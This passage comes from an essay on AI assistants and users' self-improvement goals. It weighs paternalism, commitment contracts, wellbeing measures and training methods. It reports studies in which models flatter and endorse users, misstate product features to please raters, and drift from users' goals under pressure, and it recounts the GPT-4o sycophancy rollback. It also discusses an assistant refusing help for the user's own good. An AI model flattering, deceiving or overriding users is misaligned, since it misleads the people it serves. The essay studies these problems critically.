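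Those who stopped for two weeks were 0.10 SD less lonely than the others when the block ended, and 0.16 SD less lonely two weeks later. They saw more people in person and felt better supported, but spent about as much time at work. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The effect was stronger in people who had had their accounts for longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had been using ChatGPT.

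Their mood and broader wellbeing didn't change significantly. At the later follow-up, though, they reported feeling more competent and more in control of their choices, by 0.18 SD each. These differences weren't present when the block ended, and fewer people answered the later survey (442 of the 625), so the findings need confirming. If they hold up, they are directly relevant to self-improvement, because many people who declare a goal want to become more capable, not just to have the thing done for them.

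These people had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and knowing they had given it up may have influenced how they described their social lives. The result still suggests a drawback that an assistant could easily overlook. If the runner asks it for a training plan, she gets a good one in seconds and doesn't ask the colleague who runs marathons. An assistant that considered more than her running might mention that her colleague would probably be glad to be asked.

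### Advice that takes the user's side

Many self-improvement goals involve other people, such as being more patient with one's children or keeping evenings free for a partner. An assistant that always takes the user's side could make these goals harder to reach. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

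Three experiments then tested the effects on 2,405 people. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model for eight turns. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25% higher than those who got criticism. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger, at up to 62% and 28% respectively.

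People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model that gave them more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many described the flattering model as objective or fair. People trusted a reply less when told it came from AI, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much. A warmer or cooler tone did not change that judgment either.

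The word "dependence" in the paper's title overstates the evidence, since Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people intended to come back after a single conversation. They also had no neutral condition, because people in early tests often took a neutral reply as approval. The experiments therefore compare an adviser that endorses with one that disapproves, and some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler than they would otherwise have been. People who say they are willing to apologise may not do so, although in letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

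Even with these reservations, the experiments cast serious doubt on judging an assistant by how much people like its answers. Suppose the runner's partner complains that she works every evening, and she asks her assistant whether that is fair. She will probably prefer to hear that her partner is being unreasonable, and she may trust the assistant more for saying so, even though she resolved in January to stop work at eight. Luettgau and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern outside the laboratory: people were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when the conversation contained more flattery. That result was exploratory, and people who seek compliments may also be more willing to take advice.

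### A comparison still to be made

None of these trials compared versions of the same assistant instructed to serve people's declared goals, their present requests or their wellbeing. The diabetes programme and the diet chatbot had preset targets. The French participants talked to AI because researchers told them to. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the model agreed with people, but didn't ask participants what kind of person they were trying to become. None of the trials studied what happens when someone declares a goal and later asks for the opposite.

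A developer could run such a trial by varying the instructions given to an assistant that people use every day, as the AI Security Institute has already done with a model in one experiment. Participants would state their goals at the start and then ask for whatever they liked for several months. One version of the assistant would hold them to their goals, another would do as they asked without comment, and a third would follow its best estimate of what was good for them. The researchers would have to record participants' runs with a device, ask them how they felt at random moments, and check from time to time whether they still wanted the goal.

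It would need a lot of people. For two equal groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly:

2.8 × √(2 / n)

With 4,000 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.06 SD, so a trial with three groups would need 12,000 people to stay to the end. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD would take about 4,700 people in total. Either number is small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. It would be harder to persuade the company to run a test that might show that the version people like best does them the least good.

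## When holding someone to a goal becomes paternalism

An assistant that held people to their goals for months would sometimes have to act against what they ask for in the moment. Volunteers in a trial could agree to that when they joined, but most users of ordinary assistants haven't agreed to it. If the runner's assistant keeps her from working on her report in March because it judges that stopping at eight would be good for her, she can fairly call that paternalism, though she couldn't fairly say so of every reminder.

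### Three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another when:

1. what they do, or decline to do, interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
2. they do it without her consent; and
3. they do it only because they believe it will improve her welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

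The second condition can hold even if she never objects, since someone who doesn't know what is going on hasn't consented to it. The third is about motive, so if the assistant won't open the report because its developer wants to save computing power, she has grounds for complaint, but the refusal isn't paternalistic.

Dworkin separates soft from hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him go if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew.

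A weak paternalist interferes only when the means someone has chosen are likely to defeat her own goals, while a strong paternalist will also interfere when the goals themselves seem mistaken. Either may grab a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may grab him if he jumps because he thinks it's important to be spontaneous.

The March evening involves a choice between ends, not just means, because the runner wants to finish the report as well as keep to her own plan of stopping at eight. A weak paternalist can make a driver wear a seat belt if the driver really does prefer safety to convenience, but nobody knows whether the runner prefers a free evening to a good report. An assistant that holds her to her January goal ranks her ends for her, which comes close to strong paternalism even though all the ends are hers.

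Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, asks instead whose standard the person has failed to meet. The standard may be internal to her point of view, which includes her "ideal" self, or wholly external to it. The assistant could say that it holds the runner to an internal standard, which makes its interference easier to defend, but it is still interfering.

### The arguments of Mill, Feinberg and Conly

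In an older paper also titled *Paternalism*, Dworkin writes that Mill used two kinds of argument against interfering with people for their own good. One is utilitarian, and Dworkin thinks it can support only a presumption against interference, because some interference may do more good than harm. The other rests on the absolute value of free choice. Mill wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself.

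The utilitarian argument against paternalism applies strongly to an assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we can't tell the rare helpful interference from the harmful kind, we may do better with a rule against all of it. An assistant with no information on whether the runner's job depends on the report is poorly equipped to tell them apart. Pope defends hard paternalism under seven conditions, but also lists the objection that people develop by making their own choices. That objection applies here too, because a user whose assistant closes her files every night at eight gets no practice at closing them herself.

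The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, the view that when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to give her information or point out a flaw in her reasoning. If she then makes a voluntary choice, they have to respect it.

Sarah Conly defends paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2012). She argues that people often choose means that defeat their own goals, and that the biases behind these choices are too persistent for information or nudges to correct. Stopping people can therefore get them more of what they want than respecting their choice would. She would ban cigarettes, for example, because most smokers want long and healthy lives. She defends coercion only over how people pursue their goals, and only where it works and does more good than harm.

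Conly's argument fits smoking much better than working late on a report. Smoking harms nearly everyone who does it for long, whereas working late one evening may be a mistake for one person and a good decision for another. Conly is also writing about laws, which legislators debate in public and voters can reverse. A user who dislikes her assistant's rule about evenings can switch products, but she has no vote on the rule.

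### From a reminder to a refusal

When the runner asks for help at nine, the assistant could respond in at least five ways, each firmer than the last. We assume that it cares only about her good. She never asked it to hold her to her goals, so she hasn't consented to any of the five. All five responses therefore meet the second and third conditions, and only the first condition distinguishes them.

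| What the assistant does | Does it interfere with her liberty or autonomy? | Would Feinberg's soft paternalist accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds her that it is past eight | No | Yes |
| Asks why she wants to carry on | No, if she can ignore the question | Yes |
| Argues that she should stop | Only if it deceives her | Yes, if it is honest |
| Makes her wait ten minutes | Yes | Only to check that she knows what she is choosing |
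| Refuses to help | Yes, if she depends on it for the work | Not once she has confirmed her choice |

Dworkin says that a warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy. The same is true of a reminder about eight o'clock. Sunstein would call the reminder paternalistic, but Dworkin suggests that "benevolence" would describe what Sunstein and Thaler mean just as well. A question is equally harmless as long as the user can ignore it. If the assistant won't start until she answers, it has imposed a condition on its help and delayed her.

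It is acceptable for the assistant to argue with her if it gives real reasons and she can weigh them, but not to lie to her. Suppose it says the report is due on Friday when it knows the deadline is tomorrow. This meets all three conditions even though the assistant has refused her nothing, because a lie damages her ability to decide for herself. The lie is worse than an honest ten-minute wait, even though the wait is a step further up.

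Making the runner wait ten minutes is the first step at which an honest assistant acts paternalistically. The imposition is small, and it resembles holding the man back at the bridge. But a soft paternalist would hold him only to find out whether he understands what he is doing. If the runner has already said that she knows the time, remembers her resolution and wants to finish, the assistant will learn nothing from the wait, and she will lose ten minutes of sleep.

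Refusing to help is a less clear case of paternalism than it looks. A colleague who won't help with a report at nine in the evening hasn't interfered with anyone, since the writer can carry on alone. Dworkin raises a similar doubt about a father who doesn't trust one child with money and so leaves it to another to spend in the first child's interests. The first child had no claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away. But if the runner reaches her files and her company's systems through an assistant, she may not be able to carry on without it, and its refusal is more like a car that won't start until the driver fastens her seat belt. The more of her work the assistant handles, the closer its refusal comes to stopping her from working.

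### Asking in advance to be refused

She could have made a stronger request in January: "Don't help me with work after eight, even if I beg." People call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He told the crew to ignore him if he pleaded to be untied.

The assistant's refusal in March is paternalism if only her consent at nine o'clock counts, but not if her consent in January counts, because then the assistant has her permission to refuse. Dworkin's conditions don't settle which consent counts.

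In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) starts from a scene in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down so that the ship's blacksmith can sear the wound with a hot iron. Ahab is fully conscious and understands the medical consequences, and he begs them not to do it. Schelling thinks nobody doubts the sailors did the right thing, and the film gives no sign that Ahab resented them afterwards.

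Schelling describes people like Ahab as behaving as if two selves took turns in command. He distinguishes this from an ordinary change of mood. A traveller who expects to want a late film normally books a hotel room with a television, but one with a problem of self-command asks for a room without a television because he expects to want the film. We can't tell from the runner's resolution alone whether she has this problem, but we can if she asks the assistant to refuse her.

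Schelling then asks whether we must, or even may, keep a promise to stop someone from doing something after that person releases us from it. He thinks that in familiar cases we side with the earlier self. If a man asks his friends to take his car keys once he is drunk, they keep the keys even when he demands them back, because they will have to explain themselves to him when he is sober the next day.

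But he no longer finds some of these cases easy, and he notes that joggers "do not enjoy universal sympathy". People who bound themselves to daily exercise might find it boring and regret the commitment. He also admits that he is biased, because he only thinks about whether people should get up in the morning when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed "goes unrepresented". Designers may well have a similar bias if they write an assistant's evening rules in the morning.

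Ahab's wound threatened his life, and the treatment was over quickly. The runner risks a tired morning, and she is neither drunk nor in agony. Ulysses knew exactly what the Sirens would do to him, but the runner may have learned something since January, such as that her manager has moved the deadline. Her January consent therefore carries the most weight in situations she foresaw. It covers the March evening if she said "even if I have a deadline", but may not if she said only "after eight".

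Someone must be able to release her, or she has given up too much. Mill would not have let people sell themselves into slavery, and Dworkin reads this as limiting someone's freedom now to protect her freedom later. A contract with no way out also gives up later freedom, though much less of it. But the contract achieves nothing if she can release herself at nine o'clock just by asking. One compromise is to let her cancel at any time, with effect from the next morning, as the phone limits in the *Digital Addiction* trial did. She could also set an end date and name the emergencies in which the contract doesn't apply, or give the power to release her to a friend, who can tell whether she is frightened for her job or just absorbed in a paragraph.

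GPT would follow her later instruction, so she would need a separate tool, such as software that locks her files, and would have to set it up while she still wanted it.

### Contracts that people signed and broke

Even if people can bind themselves by consenting in advance, their consent may be poor evidence that the arrangement will help them. Economists have tested this by offering people commitment devices with money at stake.

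*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports an experiment with a bank in the Philippines whose staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. The bank then tested the savers' urine for nicotine, returned the money to those who passed, and gave the rest to charity. Of the 781 people offered the account, 83 (11%) signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos (US$11) on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

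A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone a surprise test with no deposits at stake. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the comparison group, depending on how the researchers counted those who missed the test. That is a good result, since only 9% to 15% of the comparison group passed. But 66% of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits.

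The lower estimate amounts to about 27 extra non-smokers among the 781, but only 21 of the people who signed passed the later test. Either the offer also encouraged some smokers who turned it down, or chance made the effect look larger than it was. Weekly visits from a bank employee to collect deposits may also explain part of the contract's success. One woman who worked in a smoky bar told the researchers that she had kept from smoking for fear of losing her savings, and she started again after she got them back.

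Savers in another Philippine trial fared worse under their contracts. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered 423 people on low incomes an account that required regular deposits towards a goal such as school fees. Savers chose the goal, the schedule and the penalty for falling three deposits behind. Average savings rose by 429 pesos (about $10) among people offered the account, against 27 pesos in the comparison group, so a bank looking only at that figure would call the account a success.

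But of the 114 people who took it up, 63 defaulted (55%), and 31 of them lost everything they had deposited. The usual penalty was about a day's wage or a little more. Bad luck doesn't explain this well, because emergencies arrive throughout the year and 35 of the 63 stopped immediately after their opening deposit. John argues that people knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, and so chose penalties too small to change their behavior. About 80% picked the smallest penalty allowed. When the bank offered a second round, 71% of those who had defaulted declined.

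Contracts in other studies have often had similar results. In the research John surveys, only 20% of people won commercial bets on weight loss, where the average stake was $143, while 63% kept a pledge never to go 14 days without visiting a gym. People may find it easier to choose a suitable contract when it demands little of them.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) cast doubt on people's choice to be held to a goal. They asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they made enough visits in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so the only financial reason to choose it is to make oneself go. Even so, 64% chose it when the target was eight visits, 49% when it was twelve and 32% when it was sixteen.

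The researchers also offered $80 on condition that people went *fewer* than eight, twelve or sixteen times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. Of those who had chosen a contract to go more, nearly half also chose the contract to go less at the same threshold. Nobody can want both as a remedy for weak willpower. Leaving out people who failed checks of attention and understanding barely changed the result, so confusion doesn't seem to be the reason. Some people apparently misjudge what such a contract is worth to them, or accept whatever a researcher offers.

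Members who received the twelve-visit contract went to the gym about 3.5 more times. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, even when judged by their long-run preferences, the standard most favourable to their earlier selves. That estimate depends on a model of how people weigh effort against health. When the researchers told people about their past attendance and warned them that members tend to overestimate how often they go, fewer wanted a contract.

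So if an assistant asks the runner in January, "Would you like me to hold you to this?", her yes may mean little. The assistant could first show her how often in December she worked late. It could suggest a two-week trial, since most of John's defaulters had stopped depositing very early. It could also ask on another day whether she would like help to work longer in the evenings. If she says yes to that as well, she probably shouldn't make a binding commitment.

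### Concierge, collaborator or coach

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a gentler form of advance consent. They want every language model provider to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users would pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, citing evidence or the user's stated goals. The user could then overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

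On the March evening, an assistant acting as a coach might say, "You told me in January that you wanted to stop at eight, and this is the fourth late night this week. Could the last section wait until morning?" If she says no, the assistant helps her with it. Anderson and colleagues would also have it watch for patterns across conversations, such as lost sleep or growing reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether she wants it to take a different role.

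This fits Feinberg's soft paternalism closely, and much of it isn't paternalism at all, because she asked for a coach. But it gives her no Ulysses contract, since she can choose the coach on Sunday and switch to the concierge at nine on Tuesday, when present bias is strongest. Given the savings trial, that drawback may be acceptable, because a coach she can dismiss won't cost her a day's wage. The paper doesn't test whether such a coach would change what people do.

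Some people will object that training models on user preferences is the right default, and that an assistant built for wellbeing will feel intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that people who want the default can keep it. They acknowledge that long-term outcomes are hard to measure and, to address concerns about surveillance, propose collecting minimal data from people who volunteer it. They also argue that changing the product design wouldn't be enough, because a model trained to please users will still tend to do so despite any coaching instructions.

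The remaining objection is paternalism. The paper answers that users choose the mode, see its reasons and can leave. It concedes that this "does not remove all paternalism", because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and it calls for audits of these too. For example, "coach" sounds more admirable than "concierge", so a user may choose it because it is flattering. The paper's comparisons need similar care, because they liken a good assistant to a therapist and a mentor, whom adults choose, but also to a parent who refuses a child sweets.

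### An assistant that learns what works on her

A coach with a long memory could become very good at persuading one person. The legal scholar Karen Yeung anticipated this in *'Hypernudge'* (2016), which discusses systems that use large amounts of personal data to guide people's choices. She coined the term for guidance that adapts continuously to one person while the company behind it learns from everyone. An ordinary nudge, such as a speed hump, stays fixed and is the same for every driver. Google Maps tracks each driver and the traffic around her, and if she ignores a turn, it immediately works out a new route. She is free to refuse every suggestion. In Sunstein's GPS example, the driver chooses her own destination, but Yeung was concerned with the firm's control over what the driver sees.

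She worries that companies will use such methods for their own ends, and that even well-meant nudges can work by exploiting weaknesses in people's reasoning. She also doubts that notice and consent make them legitimate, because the company has so much more power than any one user. An assistant might find that the runner ignores facts about sleep but closes her laptop whenever it mentions her sister's remark about her weight. Mentioning the remark every night would help her keep her resolution, but it would also bypass her judgment, and she would have had no reason to expect it when she agreed to "personalised coaching" in January.

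People usually reply, correctly, that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and an assistant has to mention either the run or the report first. So the assistant needs some default, but that doesn't mean it should search for the sentence she finds hardest to resist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a narrower test, under which a nudge limits someone's autonomy if, once she knew about its influence, she would reject it and it would stop working. An honest nudge can still work after it is explained. In a study of end-of-life care, telling people that a default had been chosen for its effectiveness didn't weaken its effect. The assistant can say, "I'm bringing up eight o'clock because you asked me to in January, and reminders seem to help you stop." She would probably object to a similar explanation for bringing up her sister's remark.

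## Can wellbeing be measured well enough to train an assistant on it?

Existing measures of wellbeing are good enough for many comparisons, but they aren't yet good enough to serve as a training reward. An assistant can count the nights the runner closed her laptop to support its claim that its reminders seem to help. To find out whether her life is any better as a result, the developer has to ask her, and training on her answer requires expressing it as a number. The developer could use such numbers to compare two versions of an assistant even if they are only about right on average across thousands of users. Training is more demanding, because a model rewarded for a number tends to learn whatever raises it, and some of that may have nothing to do with her wellbeing.

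### Four ways to ask how someone is doing

| Measure | What people do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Say how far they agree with five statements about their life as a whole | Ordinary good and bad days |
| WHO-5, from the World Health Organization | Say how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life | Purpose, relationships and anything that pays off later |
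| Repeated sampling of mood | Answer prompts on their phone at several moments in the day | Their opinion of their life, and the moments when they ignore the phone |
| Ratings of goal attainment | Say how close they have come to a goal, sometimes against levels they set in advance | Whether the goal was worth reaching |

These measures can disagree about the same person. If the runner spends the spring training for a race, she will probably report feeling miserable when prompted on a wet evening, and her WHO-5 score may fall because she is tired, while her satisfaction with life could be rising. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the concierge, collaborator and coach, gives the similar case of an athlete who is in pain at the gym but proud of a personal record. It recommends combining established questionnaires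 with questions about the particular decision or habit. That is sensible, but a developer still has to decide how much each answer counts, which means taking a position on what wellbeing is.

Ratings also reflect temporary influences. *Income, personality, and subjective financial well-being* notes that a person's current mood or thoughts can affect how she rates her wellbeing. These influences mostly cancel out across thousands of people, but not for a single user, who may rate her life 7 on Saturday and 6 on Monday although nothing in it has changed.

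### When the same number means something different

Suppose the runner's rating rises from 6 to 7 in her first month of running and is back at 6 by June. She may have got used to being fit and really feel no better than in January. Psychologists call this adaptation, and Anderson and colleagues cite it as a reason to distrust early gains. Or she may still feel better than in January but be using the scale differently. If everyone at her running club is full of energy, she may now think that a 7 describes someone livelier than she is. Her rating would then hide a benefit she still has. Researchers can look for such a change of standard by asking her in both January and June to rate the life of the same imaginary person. If she gives that person a lower rating in June, her standard has probably risen.

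Random assignment deals with part of the problem of shifting standards, because people in both groups adapt and change theirs. It doesn't help if the assistant itself changes users' standards. An assistant that keeps telling users to be grateful for what they have might raise their wellbeing scores while their lives stay the same. One that helps a user realize she could have a job that lets her leave at six might lower her score for a year, and she could still be glad of the help.

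People also give answers they think will please. A user who has chatted with a friendly assistant every day may not want to tell it that she is worse off. The developer can ask an outside organisation to run the survey and promise that the assistant won't see the answers. But the developer can't easily hide which kind of assistant she used, and if she knows it was a coach, she may report the improvement she thinks a coach should bring.

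### Choosing something other than happiness

Even a perfect measure of happiness could be the wrong target if people want other things as well. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people about hypothetical choices. The participants were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. Some people answered two questions, which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose, while others answered just one of them.

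On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The figure varied from well below 50% to above 95%, depending on the choice, the people and how the researchers asked. Expected wellbeing was by far the best single predictor of what people chose. But among people who expected the same wellbeing from an option, choices also depended on whether they thought it would give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happier family or higher status. More people chose the better-paid option than expected it to make them happier.

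Some of the mismatches must come from careless answers. Benjamin and colleagues gave some people the same survey twice to estimate how many, and the pattern held. A bigger limitation is that the choices were hypothetical. Still, the match was weakest for choices like the ones students considered important in their own lives, and people might well bring that kind of decision to an assistant.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* discusses whether such choices are mistakes. If the runner takes the job with less sleep so that she can pay for her father's care, she may know that she will be less happy. An assistant that had learned only to raise her own ratings would try to talk her out of it. In the survey, life satisfaction predicted choices better than two questions about happiness did, which is a modest reason to prefer it as a target.

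### How many people a comparison needs

A developer that wants to know whether a new version of its assistant is better for people can assign users to the old or the new version at random. The earlier formula for the smallest detectable effect, turned round, gives the number of people it needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level:

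n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

| Effect on wellbeing | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | About 390 |
| 0.1 SD | About 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | About 6,300 |
| 0.02 SD | About 39,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, and most of the effects of phones and chatbots in large trials were nearer the bottom of this table than the top. Surveying everyone at the start reduces the number needed. If people's scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts 6,300 to about 3,200, because the number is multiplied by 1 − 0.7². But a developer should also care about small groups. If 2% of users are vulnerable, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD among them without that adjustment takes over 300,000 users in each arm of the trial.

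Large companies have enough users for a six-month trial, but they may update their models too often to complete one in time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate, the company would probably have replaced the version it tested by the time the trial finished.

### One score and hundreds of replies

A trial compares whole assistants, but training has to make particular replies more or less likely. Suppose the runner gets 300 replies between January and the end of March and then rates her life. The assistant's developer can't tell from that one rating which of the replies, if any, made her life better or worse. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

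If those replies together raised her wellbeing by 0.05 SD, the average reply contributed:

0.05 / 300 ≈ 0.00017 SD

By the formula above, detecting an effect that small would take about 560 million people in each group. Real training methods look for patterns across many conversations rather than testing replies one at a time. A few replies probably also matter far more than the rest, such as the one that got her to see a physiotherapist about her knees. But the developer doesn't know in advance which ones, and her rating also depends on her manager, her partner and the weather. Denton and colleagues argue that long-term studies generally have this problem, because so many other things influence people who use AI that it is hard to trace an outcome to something the model did.

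Training may mostly follow whichever signal is most plentiful. If a model gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on thousands of replies and a wellbeing score once a quarter, the ratings will shape it much more unless the developer gives the wellbeing score a large weight. But the score is noisy, so weighting it heavily introduces other errors.

### From cheap signals to expensive ones

Anderson and colleagues describe several signals that could fill the gap, which take very different amounts of effort to collect. The easiest is still a rating of a single reply, but the rater scores qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing instead of how much the user liked the reply. A rater might check whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to consider another person's point of view, and comforts them without endorsing everything they say.

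Their example is a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her once that the other person is probably just busy is fine, but if she hears it for weeks, she may put off facing the obvious. Each reply still looks kind to a rater who sees it alone. A checklist would favour replies that leave open whether the other person is interested. This solves credit assignment because every reply gets its own score, but it assumes that the qualities on the list do people good. Qualities that seem helpful may make no difference. In the AI Security Institute's trial, telling GPT-4o to stress safe practice or give concrete steps made no reliable difference to how people felt. A developer would need follow-up surveys to check whether the qualities on its list help users.

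A more expensive approach is to collect such surveys from some users and train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. The developer can then reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. If predicted life satisfaction is 6.0 before a reply, 6.2 after it and 6.1 after the next one, the replies earn 0.2 and −0.1. These rewards add up to the total change in the prediction, so the assistant can't accumulate reward by repeatedly raising a user's hopes and then disappointing them. The method assigns credit to individual replies, but as Anderson and colleagues point out, somebody still has to choose which outcome to predict.

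Companies that run experiments on websites and apps already use predictions of this kind. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines a surrogate index as a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-term measurements and background facts about people. Susan Athey and three colleagues developed the method, which *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) cites in a framework for evaluating chatbots. A developer might find from past users that an extra hour of sleep a night in the first week goes with wellbeing 0.10 SD higher in June, and an extra evening with friends with 0.06 SD. If a new version gives people 0.2 more hours of sleep and 0.1 more evenings with friends, the predicted effect is:

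0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.026 SD

The developer has this estimate after a week instead of six months, but it is right only if the new version affects June wellbeing solely through sleep and friends, and if those still matter as much as they did for past users. An assistant that gets people to bed by making them feel guilty would raise the index but might make them miserable. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper on recommendation systems, treats short-term outcomes as imperfect early signs of long-term ones rather than as perfect surrogates. The crudest method used in industry takes the short-run effect on a measure as an estimate of the long-run effect on it. That would be a bad mistake for wellbeing because it assumes that people never adapt.

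### Judging advice after seeing how it turned out

Another way to avoid the wait is to simulate the outcome and show it to the rater. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping advice. A customer needs, say, an 8K television, and the chatbot knows which ones are 8K. In the usual method, raters judge the conversation when it ends. In the simulated-hindsight method, they first learn what the customer bought and whether it met her needs. During training, another language model played both the customer and the rater. Then 200 people tried versions of a small chatbot trained with each method.

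| Result | Learned from immediate ratings | Learned from simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once people knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 if someone buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 if they buy a suitable product at the best price. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return their purchases. A developer who looked only at immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot and might have chosen the worse one. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings had learned to say that products had features they lacked.

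Simulated hindsight works even if the simulation is imperfect, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. The chatbot gains nothing by overselling a television if the rater is about to find out what it can do. But the simulator's errors still affect the training. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody can look up whether this particular woman will be happier if she runs. If the simulator assumes that exercise makes people happy, the assistant will learn to recommend it to everyone, including people who will hate it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes, and most self-improvement goals involve such processes.

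The most expensive signal comes from asking real users weeks later how things turned out. Training then favours whole conversations that led to less regret or more clarity over those that left people wishing they had seen the problem sooner, so nobody has to work out which reply made the difference. But the comparison is between different people, and one user's conversation may look worse than another's only because she lost her job in the meantime. Anderson and colleagues would use these follow-ups first to evaluate assistants, and as a training signal only where they have proved valid. That order seems right, because a flawed score does much less damage when it helps to choose between two finished assistants than when a model is trained for months to raise it.

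### A test of giving in

Developers can test one part of the problem without any follow-up, namely whether an assistant drifts from a user's long-term goal towards an immediate preference. GoalPref-Bench, the set of 250 scenarios from March 2026, pairs goals with conflicting preferences, such as avoiding injury and wanting extreme workouts. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, one model, Qwen3 235B, played both the adviser and the user for ten rounds. The simulated user resisted anything that took effort and asked for shortcuts. After each round, GPT-4o mini judged whether the adviser had moved towards the preference and away from the goal.

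The odds that the adviser's reply favoured the preference rose by roughly 40% with each round. If 5% of replies favoured it in the first round, at that rate about 55% would by the tenth. Giving the adviser a profile of the user made no difference, but the adviser gave in much more often when the user also argued from personal experience, bringing in family, feelings and events from her life.

This suggests that an assistant may start out defending the runner's goal and abandon it if she complains for long enough. But the evidence comes from one model arguing with itself, and people are rarely so persistent. The scoring is also seriously flawed as a guide to good advice, because it counts any change of mind as giving in. If the runner says that her mother is ill and the evenings are her only time to visit, an adviser ought to change its mind, yet one that ignored everything she said would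 get a perfect score. A better test would include some users who have good reasons to drop their goals, and give credit for telling them apart from users who don't.

### What happened when ChatGPT learned from thumbs

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had been trained with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.

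Before its release, the update did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since promised to block releases over doubts like the testers', even when the metrics are good.

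Nobody measured how OpenAI's update affected people's wellbeing, and the company called its account of the causes an early assessment. Even so, the episode is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer both as a training signal and as the test meant to catch the resulting problem.

### Models that find the users who can be fooled

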